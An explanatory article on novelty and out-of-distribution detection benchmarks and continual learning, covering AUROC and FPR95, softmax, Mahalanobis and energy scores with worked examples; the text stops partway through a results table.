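# Fixed class splits in novelty and out-of-distribution detection benchmarks, and what they miss when new classes keep arriving

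## How novelty detectors are tested, and what continual learning is

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model has learned. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal gives one of ten labels to every picture, even a picture of a lorry, because it has no "none of these" option. A novelty detector gives each input a score and flags those with low scores. Researchers have mostly tested such detectors on finished models, with one fixed set of learned classes and one fixed set of novel data. Many models, however, have to learn new classes after their first training. Continual learning studies training in stages, and its experiments show how detectors perform as the set of learned classes grows. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, and *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026)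 describes image classification as still the primary domain of continual learning studies.

*Continual Novelty Detection* (Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving model trained to recognise cars and pedestrians. On the road, the camera picks up things that are neither, such as e-scooters, which hardly existed a decade before the paper. An e-scooter rider looks much like a pedestrian but can travel at 45 km/h. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, warn that a system that mistakes one for the other gives the car's path planner wrong information. The model should therefore flag the rider as novel. People can later label the flagged images and train the model on them, which adds "e-scooter rider" as a third class. Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) did something close to this second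 step in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*. They knew of no vision model that detected e-scooter riders, so they collected a dataset and retrained an existing network to tell riders from pedestrians.

### Features, logits and scores

In a neural network that classifies images, the body of the network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe it in compressed form. The last layer, often called the head, computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are called logits, and the network outputs the label with the largest one. The driving model has two logits, one for "car" and one for "pedestrian", so it outputs one of those two labels whatever the camera shows.

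An in-distribution (ID) input comes from a class the model has already learned, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) or "novel" input comes from outside those classes. A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x from the features, the logits or both, and a higher score means that the input is more likely ID. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) treats x as ID if S(x) ≥ η, where η is a threshold, and as OOD otherwise. Some authors give OOD inputs the higher scores instead, and multiplying by −1 converts one convention into the other.

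Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute their scores from an already trained classifier without changing its weights. In *OpenOOD*, a software library and benchmark for detection methods, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) count this as a practical advantage because a detector can be added without repeating a compute-heavy training run.

### The fixed-split test

In the usual test, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They then freeze its weights and run the detector on two groups of images not used in training: the dataset's own test images, which are ID, and images from other classes, which are OOD. Finally, they measure how well the detector's scores separate the two groups.

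The OOD images can come from a different dataset whose classes do not overlap with the training classes. Researchers can also split a single dataset by class, for example by training on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and holding back the other four as novel. Benchmarks also distinguish near-OOD data, which resemble the ID classes, from far-OOD data, which clearly differ from them. In every version, the split between ID classes and OOD images stays fixed throughout the test, and researchers test one network at one point in time.

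### AUROC and FPR95

Papers mostly report two numbers, both of which can be calculated by hand for a small example. Suppose a detector gives five ID inputs the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and four OOD inputs the scores 5, 4, 2 and 1.

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Five ID and four OOD inputs form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. Each of the ID inputs with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 ranks above all four OOD inputs, which gives 16 correctly ordered pairs. The ID input with a score of 3 ranks above only the OOD inputs with scores of 2 and 1, which adds two. The AUROC is 18/20, or 90%. A tie would count as half a pair (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). A detector that scores at random gets 50% on average, and one that scores every ID input above every OOD input gets 100%.

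AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold drops from above 9 to below 1. It reaches 80% of ID inputs before any OOD input is accepted, stays there while the OOD inputs scoring 5 and 4 are accepted, and rises to 100% when the threshold reaches 3. The area under it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.9, which matches the 90% above.

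AUROC sums over all thresholds instead of using one, and it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling all nine scores or adding 100 to each leaves the AUROC at 90%, and ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, point out that the same holds for any transformation that keeps the scores in order. ID scores of 9 and 8 against OOD scores of 2 and 1 give an AUROC of 100%, but so do ID scores of 5.2 and 5.1 against OOD scores of 5.0 and 4.9, where a tiny error in placing the threshold would make the detector misclassify inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the standard metrics for ignoring the size of the gap between ID and OOD scores.

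FPR95 (FPR stands for false positive rate) does use a threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With five ID inputs, accepting four reaches only 80%, so the threshold must drop to 3 to accept all five. The OOD inputs that score 5 and 4 then pass too, which is two out of four, so the FPR95 is 50%. This high rate is due to a single low-scoring ID input. A threshold of 6 would reject only that ID input and accept no OOD inputs.

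An AUROC of about 90% with an FPR95 of about 50% also occurs in real experiments. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a detector called ODIN, which uses the classifier's output probabilities after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image. Its AUROC was 89.9% on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images, it also accepted 50.9% of the house numbers. On another OOD set, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection, the same detector had an AUROC of 99.1% and accepted 4.3% of the OOD images.

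FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because some authors treat ID inputs as the "positive" class and others treat OOD inputs that way. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found authors citing one another while switching between the two conventions without explanation. With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy case, catching all four OOD inputs takes a threshold just above 5, which flags one of the five ID inputs, so FPR95 is 20% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

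A detector in use needs a single threshold, set before any novel inputs arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks often fit a separate threshold to each pair of ID and OOD datasets. They recommend setting one threshold on the ID data, or on an OOD set not used in the final evaluation, and keeping it the same for every OOD dataset.

### The simplest score

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the score that most later work takes as its starting point, the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns logits z₁, …, z_C for C classes into probabilities that add up to one:

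p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The score is the largest of these probabilities. If the driving model gives a picture the logits 4 for "car" and 1 for "pedestrian", the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 0.95. If a picture of an e-scooter rider gets the logits 1 and 1.5, the probabilities are about 0.38 and 0.62, and the score is 0.62. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the car and flag the rider. It would miss a rider whose picture got the logits 1 and 4, because that picture would also score 0.95.

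The score relies on the observation that correctly classified inputs tend to get higher maximum probabilities than novel ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on images, text and speech. With photographs of scenes as OOD data, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 95%, and a classifier for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, reached 91%. The probabilities were a poor measure of confidence. When given random noise, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average top probability of 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because most real digits scored even higher. The method was much weaker when the novel data resembled the training data. A model that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text reached an AUROC of only 61% when the OOD words came from blogs, whose style Hendrycks and Gimpel call atypically close to newswire.

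*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls their score a baseline that is not trivial to beat. The score needs only a classifier's logits, so it is easy to apply to a network that is still being trained.

### Learning classes in sequence

A network trained in stages tends to forget what it learned earlier, a problem that a fixed class split does not test. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that training on new data adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on that data, which is likely to move them away from the values that worked for the old data. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that simple networks lost most of what they had learned after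 even a little training on something else, contrary to a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the many small changes might mostly cancel out. The effect has been called "catastrophic forgetting" ever since. The same network can learn both sets of data when they are mixed during training, so limited capacity does not explain the forgetting.

Researchers usually study continual learning by dividing a dataset's classes into groups, called tasks, which the network learns in sequence, one task per step. Average accuracy at the end doesn't distinguish forgetting old tasks from failing to learn new ones. A network with 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network with 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one. Researchers therefore also report forgetting, which ElAraby and colleagues define for each task as the network's best accuracy on it before the final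 step minus its accuracy at the end. If accuracy on a task peaks at 90% when the network learns it and is 60% at the end, forgetting is 30 percentage points.

The difficulty of continual learning depends on what the network receives at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) uses the example of a program that learns about cats and dogs first, and about cows and horses later. In task-incremental learning, the program is told which task each test picture belongs to. It only has to choose between cat and dog, or between cow and horse, and it can keep a separate output head for each pair. In class-incremental learning, the program isn't told the task, and a single classifier has to choose among all four animals, though it never trained on cats and cows together. A novelty detector for the driving model is in the class-incremental situation, because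 the pictures it receives aren't labelled by training step.

*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) sets three conditions for a class-incremental learning method. The method must learn from a stream in which different classes appear at different times. At any time, it must provide a competitive classifier for all classes seen so far. Its memory and computation must stay bounded, or grow very slowly with the number of classes. The last condition rules out the obvious solution, which is to store all the data and retrain on everything whenever a new class arrives. That solution, called joint training, is used as a baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost by learning classes in sequence.

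Several families of methods try to close the gap, and they often appear in combination:

- Replay keeps a small store of old training examples, the replay buffer, and mixes them into the training on new classes. Rebuffi and colleagues fix the total size of the store and divide it equally among the classes. Under that rule a buffer of 2,000 images holds 200 per class after ten classes, but only 20 per class after a hundred.
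- Distillation uses the old network as a teacher. Before the update, the method records the old network's outputs on the training images, and during the update it penalises the new network for departing from them on the old classes. Learning without Forgetting does this with images of the new classes alone; iCaRL adds stored images of the old ones.
- Parameter regularisation estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Elastic weight consolidation is the best-known example.
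- Architecture-based methods add new parts to the network, or reserve parts of it, for each task.
- Template-based methods store a summary of each class, such as the average of its features, and assign an input to the class whose summary fits best.

The comparison by van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias shows how much the performance of these methods depends on the test setting. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. All the networks used the same early layers, which were trained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen. The table gives the accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one.

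| Training method | Task given at test time | Task not given |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 61.4% | 7.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| Learning without Forgetting (distillation) | 78.6% | 25.6% |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 76.4% | 37.6% |
| Joint training | 78.8% | 49.8% |

When the task is given, distillation nearly matches joint training. Without it, plain sequential training falls to 7.7%, below the 10% a network would get by classifying the last ten classes perfectly and all others wrongly. Elastic weight consolidation does little better. The paper's hypothesis is that protecting old knowledge does not help a network compare classes it never saw together, whereas replay shows it old and new classes together during training. Replay still scores 12 points below joint training.

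*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap on the same ten-task division with a different network and a buffer of 2,000 images. Joint training ended at 70.5%, and the best of the 15 continual learning methods at 45.2%. That method, BiC, corrects the logits for recency bias, the tendency of a network trained in sequence to give higher logits to the classes it learned most recently. Newer approaches start from a large pretrained network and change little of it. Udayangani and colleagues work with a type that freezes the pretrained network and learns a small set of extra parameters, called prompts, for each task, so it needs no replay buffer.

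### From OOD to ID

Whether an input is OOD depends on both the picture and the classes the model has learned so far. Flagging an e-scooter rider is correct before the driving model trains on e-scooters and an error afterwards. ElAraby and colleagues call the boundary of what counts as OOD a "moving target". The boundary moves even if the model forgets nothing, because the set of ID classes still grows. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, companies tend to retrain their networks from scratch on all the data, which avoids forgetting but at great cost.

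Researchers handle the change from OOD to ID in different ways. Udayangani and colleagues use the classes of the next task as OOD data, so those classes are OOD in one test and ID in later ones. ElAraby and colleagues use OOD images whose classes appear in no task, so they can track the same images through the whole sequence.

Relabelling alone can change the AUROC substantially, as the nine scores from the toy case show. Suppose the OOD inputs at 2 and 1 were e-scooter riders and the model has now trained on e-scooters, but its scores have not changed. The ID scores are then 9, 8, 7, 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the OOD scores are 5 and 4. Eight of the 14 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC drops from 90% to 57%. If the riders had been the inputs at 5 and 4, the AUROC would have risen to 100%. In practice, training also changes the scores. It should raise the scores of e-scooter riders, but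 it can also shift those of cars and pedestrians. A test that scores one frozen network once cannot measure either change.

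## The Mahalanobis score

The maximum softmax probability compares classes with one another, so it can be high for an input that resembles none of them if one class fits less badly than the rest. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead scores an input by how far its features lie from those of the nearest class. This score needs a stored summary of the training data's features, and that summary goes out of date when the network learns something new.

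### Means, covariance and distance

Once a classifier has finished training, Lee and colleagues run its training images through the network again and collect the features f(x). They average the features of each class c to get the class mean μ_c. They then compute a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how pairs of features vary together:

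Σ = (1/N) · sum over all N training images of (f(x) − μ_c)(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ, where c is the class of x

The score of a new input is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to a class mean. The maximum picks the nearest class, and the minus sign gives inputs closer to a class mean higher scores.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to dividing by the variance in each direction. Suppose a class has its mean at (0,0), a variance of 9 along the first feature and a variance of 1 along the second. The squared Euclidean distance from the mean is 16 for an input at (4,0) and 9 for one at (0,3). But members of the class often differ from the mean by 4 along the first feature and hardly ever by 3 along the second. Dividing by the variances gives 16/9 ≈ 1.8 for the first input and 9 for the second, so the more unusual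 input is now farther from the mean.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested where the benefit comes from by computing the distance along only some of the directions in which features vary. It found that the directions with little variance carry information critical for spotting anomalies, even though that information may be of little use for telling the classes apart. These directions have little effect on Euclidean distance.

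Lee and colleagues justify the score by noting that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and all classes share the same Σ, then the correct class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, since softmax can work well on features that are not Gaussian. Lee and colleagues write only that trained features "might" follow such a distribution, and their evidence is that assigning images to the nearest mean by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax classifier.

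The same derivation explains why softmax can be confident far from all the data. The term f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the probabilities. In the driving model, the mean for cars is (4,0), the mean for pedestrians is (−4,0) and the covariance is the identity matrix, so the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance. Inputs at (4,0) and (4,10) both get a probability of practically 100% for "car", because each one's squared distance to the car mean is 64 less than its squared distance to the pedestrian mean, but their Mahalanobis scores are 0 and −100.

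### Input perturbation and layer weights

Lee and colleagues add two steps to the basic score. The input perturbation changes every pixel of the image by a small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the score:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

The detector then scores x′ instead of x. The step helps if the scores of ID images rise more than those of OOD images. ODIN uses a similar step based on the softmax probability.

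The other addition uses several layers of the network instead of only the last one before the head. Lee and colleagues store means and a covariance for the output of each block of layers, compute a score M_ℓ for each block, and sum the scores with weights α_ℓ. Earlier layers often separated ID from OOD images better than the final features did.

Lee and colleagues chose the settings for both steps on a validation set of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images. They used this set to select ε and to fit the layer weights with logistic regression, a simple model that learns a weighted sum to separate two groups. The OOD images came from the same dataset as the OOD images in the test, so a detector tested on house numbers had already been tuned on other house numbers.

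A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) argued that the evaluation should assume no knowledge of the OOD set, because otherwise the task is ordinary two-class classification. The same reviewer asked why all classes should share one covariance and why the perturbation helps. Lee and colleagues had also tried a version that needs no OOD data, fitting the settings on ID images altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes pixels slightly to make a classifier err.

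### The original results

The main experiments used DenseNet and ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For networks trained on either CIFAR dataset, the OOD data came from SVHN, Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and LSUN (photographs of scenes). For networks trained on SVHN, the OOD data came from CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN.

The contribution of each step is visible for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data.

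| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, basic | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis with layer weights | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The basic score beat the maximum softmax probability but not ODIN, whose settings Lee and colleagues had also tuned on OOD images. With both additions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was between 97.2% and 99.9% in all 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, while ODIN's ranged from 85.2% to 99.2%.

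Much of that lead depended on the tuning data. The next table shows AUROC for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| OOD data | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN, tuned on the same OOD dataset | Mahalanobis, tuned on the same OOD dataset | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.5% | 93.9% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.2% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| LSUN | 75.8% | 85.6% | 98.2% | 82.3% |

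Lee and colleagues say that their method, tuned on FGSM images, outperforms even ODIN tuned on OOD data. In this table, it does so only on Tiny ImageNet, by 0.3 points. The loss was much smaller for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the FGSM version still reached 95.5% on SVHN and at least 99% on the other two datasets.

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much detectors gain from this kind of fitting by leaving out an entire OOD dataset instead of some of its images. They didn't test the 2018 layer weights, but they fit linear models to a network's features in a similar way. On CIFAR-100, such a model reached an average AUROC of 94.5% when the fit had included images from the test's OOD dataset, and 74.7% when it had not. A score with nothing fitted to OOD data reached 80.8%, so the fitted model did worse than no fitting when the novel images came from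 a new source. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation dataset did not cause this problem.

The test images were also easier to detect than they looked. *CSI* (2020) found that faulty image operations had left artificial noise in the resized LSUN and ImageNet images in common use, and that a simple measure of smoothness detected these images surprisingly well. Lee and colleagues used downsized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images, citing the ODIN code release as the source, so the noise probably improved their results on these two datasets. The cropped images in the same release had a black frame two pixels wide, and the Mahalanobis detector's results changed noticeably when *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) removed it.

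### Mahalanobis++

Later work mostly dropped the layer weights and used only the features just before the head. This version worked very well on some networks and badly on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, an OOD dataset cleaned of images that show any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The less accurate classifier, a vision transformer, had an FPR95 of 31.3%, compared with 58.2% for the more accurate SwinV2-B.

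They trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors, √(f₁² + f₂² + …). The lengths varied widely in SwinV2-B, both within classes and between them. If the model's 1,024 features followed the assumed Gaussian distributions, nearly all vectors of a class would have about the same length. Longer vectors got lower scores, whether the image was ID or OOD.

Müller and Hein then rescaled the features of the OOD images and left the ID images alone. At twice the original length, the detector caught every OOD image. At half the length it accepted all of them, and it still did when the features were all zeros. After division by the covariance, the squared distance between a training image and its own class mean averages exactly the number of features, here 1,024. An all-zero vector therefore passes as ID if its squared distance to some class mean is below roughly 1,024. Plain black or single-colour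 images tend to produce short feature vectors, which explains why Mahalanobis detectors had often missed them.

The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8), for example, both become (0.6, 0.8), so only the direction counts. Normalising also brought the classes closer to the shared covariance that the score assumes. For SwinV2-B, a measure of how much class variances deviate from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

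Müller and Hein compared the two versions on 44 ImageNet classifiers and eight CIFAR-100 classifiers. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Test | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five OOD datasets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| ImageNet, near-OOD datasets only | 62.5% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet, NINCO only | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-100, six OOD datasets | 52.5% | 44.1% |

Normalising the feature vectors improved the result for 41 of the 44 ImageNet models. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose training recipe already produces feature vectors of similar length. On artificial far-OOD images such as noise, the unnormalised score failed 10 of 17 tests with SwinV2-B, and the normalised score failed none. Near-OOD images remain hard: the normalised score still accepted more than half of them as in-distribution on average.

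More recent scores build on the same distances. *MahaVar* (2026) adds the variance of an input's distances to all the class means, which tends to be large when the input is close to one class and far from the others. Lee and Kang's score combines this variance with the nearest distance, has no tuned constant, and beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks.

### Stored statistics in a changing network

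All these versions compare a new input with numbers computed earlier. For 100 classes and 512 features, the detector stores 100 means of 512 numbers each and a 512 × 512 covariance matrix. Computing them takes one pass over the training images, which the detector doesn't need afterward. The comparison makes sense only if the same network produces f(x) for the new input and produced the means. This is always true in the fixed-split test, but in continual learning, training on a new task changes the weights, so the same picture of a car gets different features.

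Suppose again that the covariance is the identity matrix and that the driving model stored its mean for cars at (4,0). Training on e-scooters then moves the features of cars to around (2,2). A car picture at the new centre has a squared distance from the stored mean of (2 − 4)² + (2 − 0)² = 8, while a novel input at (5,2) has one of (5 − 4)² + (2 − 0)² = 5. The scores are −8 and −5, so the detector ranks the novel input as more likely ID than the most typical car. If the detector used the current mean at (2,2), the squared distances would be 0 for the car and 9 for the novel input.

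This can happen even if the classifier has forgotten nothing. Its head can adapt along with the features and still label every car correctly, while the stored mean stays at (4,0).

Normalising the features doesn't solve the problem either. Scaled to length one, the stored mean becomes (1, 0), the car (0.71, 0.71) and the novel input (0.93, 0.37). The squared distances from the mean are about 0.59 for the car and 0.14 for the novel input, so the novel input still wrongly ranks as closer to the mean than the car.

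The covariance goes out of date too. If training doubled the spread of the car features in every direction, the squared distances of ordinary cars would be four times as large on average, even if the mean were correct. A threshold set before the update would then reject many of them.

### The incremental update

Lee and colleagues did consider new classes. To add class C + 1 to a detector with C classes, they compute the mean and covariance of the new class from its labelled images and update the shared covariance:

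Σ ← C/(C + 1) · Σ + 1/(C + 1) · Σ_{C+1}

If cars and pedestrians each have a variance of 1 along some feature and e-scooter riders have a variance of 4, adding e-scooter riders raises the shared variance from 1 to (2 × 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The means of the old classes don't change.

This update is correct as long as the network is frozen, which Lee and colleagues assume. They train a classifier on many base classes and use its features to tell new classes apart without further training. In one experiment they trained a ResNet on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the other half one class at a time. They measured the area under the curve of base-class accuracy against new-class accuracy, which is different from AUROC. The Mahalanobis classifier reached 40.0%, against 32.9% for plain distance to the class means and 32.7% for a softmax classifier whose last layer they retrained with a small store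 of old images. The experiment measured only classification, with fixed features. It did not test whether the score still recognised novel inputs as classes were added.

When the network does change, the update adds a correct mean for the new class next to outdated means for the old ones, and it blends a current covariance into an outdated one. Recomputing these statistics requires the old images, and continual learning methods often keep few or none of them. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) notes that without the old images, the true means under the updated network cannot be recomputed exactly. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) calls the gap between a stored mean and the true one "prototype drift", and notes that it also biases classifiers that pick the nearest mean towards the most recently learned classes.

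With a replay buffer, the method can partly repair the score by running the stored images through the new network and averaging their features again. With 20 random images per class and 512 features, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the recomputed mean and the true mean would be about 512/20 ≈ 26. This is small compared with the squared distance of 512 between a typical image and its own class mean.

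Without stored images, researchers estimate the drift from the current task's data. *EFC++* (2025) estimates it from how the features of closely related new classes moved during training. In the driving model, the features of e-scooter riders would indicate how far the mean for pedestrians has shifted. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) uses altered images as stand-ins for each old class and passes them through the old and new networks. It shifts the stored mean by the average difference between the two sets of features. It also fits a matrix W that maps old features to new ones, and uses it to update the class covariance from Σ_c to WΣ_cWᵀ.

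Such an estimate can help even if it is imperfect. If the stand-ins for cars moved by (−1.8, 1.9), the corrected mean would be (2.2, 1.9). The squared distance from that mean would be 0.05 for the car centre at (2,2) and 7.85 for the novel input at (5,2), so the novel input would again be farther away. The estimate fails if the stand-ins move differently from real cars, and nobody can check that directly without old images.

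Another option is to keep the features fixed. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) takes features from a pretrained model, adds a mean for each new class and keeps the original covariance. The old means stay valid, but the features cannot adapt to the new classes, and the score treats those classes as if they varied in the same way as the initial ones. Gupta and colleagues instead applied the 2018 update to networks that kept training, without recomputing the old statistics. The Mahalanobis score then did worse than simple logit-based scores with almost every continual learning method.

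## The energy score and ViM

A score computed only from the current logits has no stored statistics that can go out of date. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a score, which uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. Logits leave out part of the information in the features. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) added a term that recovers some of it, but that term depends on stored statistics.

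### The energy score

For an input with logits z₁, …, z_C, the score is

S(x) = T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_C/T))

where log is the natural logarithm and T, the temperature, is a positive constant. Liu and colleagues define the energy as −S(x), so OOD inputs should have high energy. "Energy score" below always means S(x).

With T = 1, the score is a smoothed version of the largest logit. It always exceeds the largest logit, and the difference is largest, at log C, when all logits are equal.

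Suppose the driving model gives a picture of a car the logits 10 and 8, and gives a novel picture the logits 3 and 1. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 2 in both cases, so both pictures get a maximum softmax probability of 0.88. Their energy scores are 10 + log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 10.1 and 3 + log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 3.1. A threshold of 5 on the energy score therefore separates the two pictures, which no threshold on the maximum softmax probability can do.

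Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind from a CIFAR-10 classifier. A CIFAR-10 image and a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The two scores have a simple relation at T = 1:

log(maximum softmax probability) = largest logit − S(x)

The largest logit and S(x) both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs.

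When Liu and colleagues raised the temperature T from 1 to 1,000, FPR95 got worse. At high temperatures, the score ranks inputs by their average logit instead of their largest one. The logits (10, 0) and (6, 6) have energy scores of 10.0 and 6.7 at T = 1, but 19.5 and 19.9 at T = 20, so their order reverses. Liu and colleagues recommend T = 1, so the score has no parameter to tune.

### The link to input density

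Liu and colleagues also call the score provably aligned with the density of the inputs, meaning how likely an input is under the distribution of the training data. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had worked out this reading of a classifier. They treat the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised joint probability of the input and the class:

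p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one over all inputs and classes. Summing over the classes gives p(x) = (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)) / Z, so

log p(x) = S(x) − log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a large network, but it is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by S(x) is the same as ranking them by p(x). Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the ordinary softmax probabilities.

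The p(x) in this derivation is the density that the logits define, and ordinary training does not make it match the density of the data. Adding the same number to all logits of an input leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged, and the number can differ from input to input. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and have identical training losses, yet rank the same inputs differently by energy. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that the logits can be shifted this way and add a second training objective that fits p(x) to the data.

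Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a counterexample with Gaussian classes. It fits the driving model from the Mahalanobis section, with class means at (4,0) and (−4,0). Logits equal to −½ times the squared distance to each mean give the correct class probabilities. A last layer that can only compute weighted sums gets the same probabilities from the logits 4x₁ for "car" and −4x₁ for "pedestrian", where x₁ is the first feature.

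| Input | Energy score from the distance logits | Energy score from the weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| (4,0), the centre of the cars | 0 | 16 |
| (4,10) | −50 | 16 |
| (10,0) | −18 | 40 |

The distance logits rank the three inputs by their true density. The weighted sums give the input at (4,10) the same score as the most typical car, and the input at (10,0) a much higher one.

Morteza and Li's remedy, GEM, computes the energy score from the distance logits, using class means and a shared covariance estimated from the training features. GEM reduced the average FPR95 from 73.6% to 57.0% on CIFAR-100 but increased it from 33.0% to 37.2% on CIFAR-10. Its results were almost identical to those of the Mahalanobis score, which needs the same stored statistics. GEM also relies on the Gaussian assumption to match the density. In a toy example in *ConjNorm* (2024), the GEM score differs visibly from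 the true density when one of two classes follows a Gamma distribution.

A better density estimate would not necessarily make a better detector. Grathwohl and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with their extra objective, with house numbers as the OOD data. Its density reached an AUROC of 67%, while its maximum softmax probability reached 89%. Glow, a generative model that estimates density directly, had an AUROC of 5% because it nearly always assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The energy score of an ordinary classifier reached 91% in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

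Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They prove that ranking inputs by the true density of the ID data is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates ID data from uniform noise. Such a classifier needs to learn little about what distinguishes a car from an e-scooter rider.

Liu and colleagues' second argument concerns training. The usual classification loss raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. If training moves the logits of a car picture from (0, 0) to (5, −5), its energy score rises from 0.7 to 5.0. The scores of ID inputs therefore tend to rise during training. The loss contains no OOD inputs, so their scores change only as a side effect, and whether they stay lower has to be tested by experiment.

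### The CIFAR experiments

Liu and colleagues trained one WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100. They tested both on six OOD datasets: textures, house numbers, photographs of places (Places365), a cropped and a resized version of LSUN, and the scene dataset iSUN. The table gives averages over the six. The methods in the last two rows also train on outlier images.

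| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.0% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 91.1% | 74.6% | 77.4% |
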